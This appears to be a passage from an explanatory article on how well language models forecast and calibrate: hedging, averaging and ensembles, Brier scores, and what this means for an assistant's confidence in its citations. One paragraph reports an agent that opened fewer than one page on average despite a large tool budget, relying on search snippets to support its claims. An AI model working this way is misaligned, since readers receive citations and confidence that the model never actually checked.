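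Models can also appear to hedge. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on Polymarket questions without search or market prices. On about 1,500 questions resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so the models added only a little information. The researchers describe the Claude models as converging on the same hedged predictions.

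Hedging and overconfidence can occur together. Suppose that 30% of events happen overall, and a model assigns a probability of 60% to each event in a group of which 40% happen. Its forecast is moderate, but further from 30% than its information justifies. A forecaster with little information should stay close to the overall frequency.

In *TimeSeek*, models did worst when the market price was close to 0 or 100%. Hedging may be one reason. If the market price is 97% and a model's forecast is 88% for an event that happens, the model's squared error is 16 times as large. But some disagreements were larger than that. When the market price was within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%, Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed from it by more than 20 points in about a third of cases, and the market was closer to the outcome in about 80% of those. When the market price was close to 50%, Claude was closer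 in 81% of disagreements that large.

Good human forecasters are sometimes right to give more extreme probabilities than a market does. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the two groups' forecasts for 16 US Senate races, as they stood the day before the election. Superforecasters gave the Democrats an 85% chance in Ohio and 84% in Michigan, against 74% and 75% on Polymarket, and the Democrats won both. The Superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat also won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. Sixteen races on one night are weak evidence, since a national swing toward one party affects all of them.

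### What averaging does

Averaging reduces errors that forecasters make independently, but it can leave the result too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. The average is 70%, although someone who had both pieces of evidence should be more confident. Adding their log odds takes this into account:

σ(logit(0.70) + logit(0.70)) ≈ 0.84.

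If two forecasters each give a probability of 70% after reading the same article, their combined forecast should be 70%. The best way to combine forecasts therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. Researchers who combine human forecasts often push the average away from 50% to account for information the forecasters don't share.

Models probably share more errors than people do, since they learn from similar data and find similar pages. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between different models' errors rose from 0.42 on events before 2025 to 0.62 on later ones. Averaging the models' forecasts can do little to correct errors they all make.

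In practice, a few good models together forecast better than one alone, and adding many more does not help. In the spring tournament on Metaculus, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

A well-chosen pair of weaker models can forecast as well as a stronger one. Peng and colleagues formed pairs from 70 forecasting models on ForecastBench, leaving out the strongest model in each of 16 comparison groups, and used earlier questions to set each model's weight. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model. These gains generally came with good calibration, and correcting each model separately did not usually explain them.

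Averaging repeated forecasts from one model helps less with calibration. When Dai and colleagues averaged ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B, the Brier score improved from 0.158 to 0.143, about as much as with Platt scaling. But ECE fell only from 0.111 to 0.097, because the average of forecasts that are all too extreme is still too extreme.

### What carries over to citations?

The main difference is that a model can check a citation before it writes the claim. A forecaster can't check whether it will rain tomorrow, but an assistant that cites a page for the Moon's distance can open the page and look for the figure. Dai and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more knowledge could remove from randomness in the event itself. Forecasts involve both, but citations involve almost no randomness, so any remaining doubt usually means that the model hasn't read enough or that the case is borderline.

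A calibrated forecast of 70% may be the best anyone can do, while a calibrated 70% for a citation often means the model hasn't finished checking the source. Suppose an assistant has seen only search snippets for 100 citations, gives each a confidence of 0.70, and 70 of them are supported. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. It then reads the pages and finds that 65 clearly support their claims and 25 clearly don't, so it gives these confidences of 1 and 0. The other ten are borderline, and it gives them 0.50. If judges accept five of those ten, the assistant is still perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score improves to 0.025.

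Agents don't always do this reading. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 could make up to 100 tool calls per forecast but opened fewer than one page on average. It relied mostly on short extracts in the search results. An extract may be enough to change a forecast, but it often can't show whether the page supports every detail of the sentence citing it.

In borderline cases, a model can't remove all uncertainty about a citation by reading the source more closely. If eight out of ten careful readers would accept the citation, 0.80 is a sensible confidence. Forecasting platforms avoid much of this problem by naming in advance the source that will settle each question. The criteria for citations are looser, so researchers can mistake disagreement among judges for poor calibration by the model.

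A method like BBC could use that disagreement by training on several readers' verdicts on the same citation instead of on human forecasts. Its mean would estimate the chance that a reader accepts the citation, and its variance would measure the uncertainty in that estimate. The calibrator would also need the source's text as input, because a claim and a confidence score alone can only show which kinds of claims tend to have bad citations. None of the forecasting studies tried this.

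Weather forecasters benefit from making similar judgments repeatedly and learning whether each one was right. Models that cite sources also make similar judgments repeatedly, but they rarely get feedback on whether their citations were accurate. Most readers don't open the links, and the judgments of those who do seldom reach the model. Human authors get little feedback either, and about one in six of their citations in medical journals is inaccurate. But feedback on citations would be much quicker to produce than feedback on forecasts, which can take months, because someone only has to read the cited page.

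A forecaster who believes that rain has a 60% chance should say 60%, but an assistant that gives its citation a 60% chance of being right can look for a better source, weaken the claim or leave it out. A system that did this well would show readers mostly high-confidence citations, which would make its calibration harder to test. Estimating a support rate of about 95% to within two percentage points takes more than 450 independent citations.

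Some mistakes are common to forecasting and citing sources. Wang and colleagues asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September 2026. The agents found the production schedule for a gold coin, applied it to all Trump coins and gave "yes" a chance of at most 35%. The Mint released a $1 coin in time. The schedule was accurate and on the right topic, but it concerned a different coin. Unsupported citations often have the same flaw, in that the source is accurate and on topic but doesn't address the specific claim.
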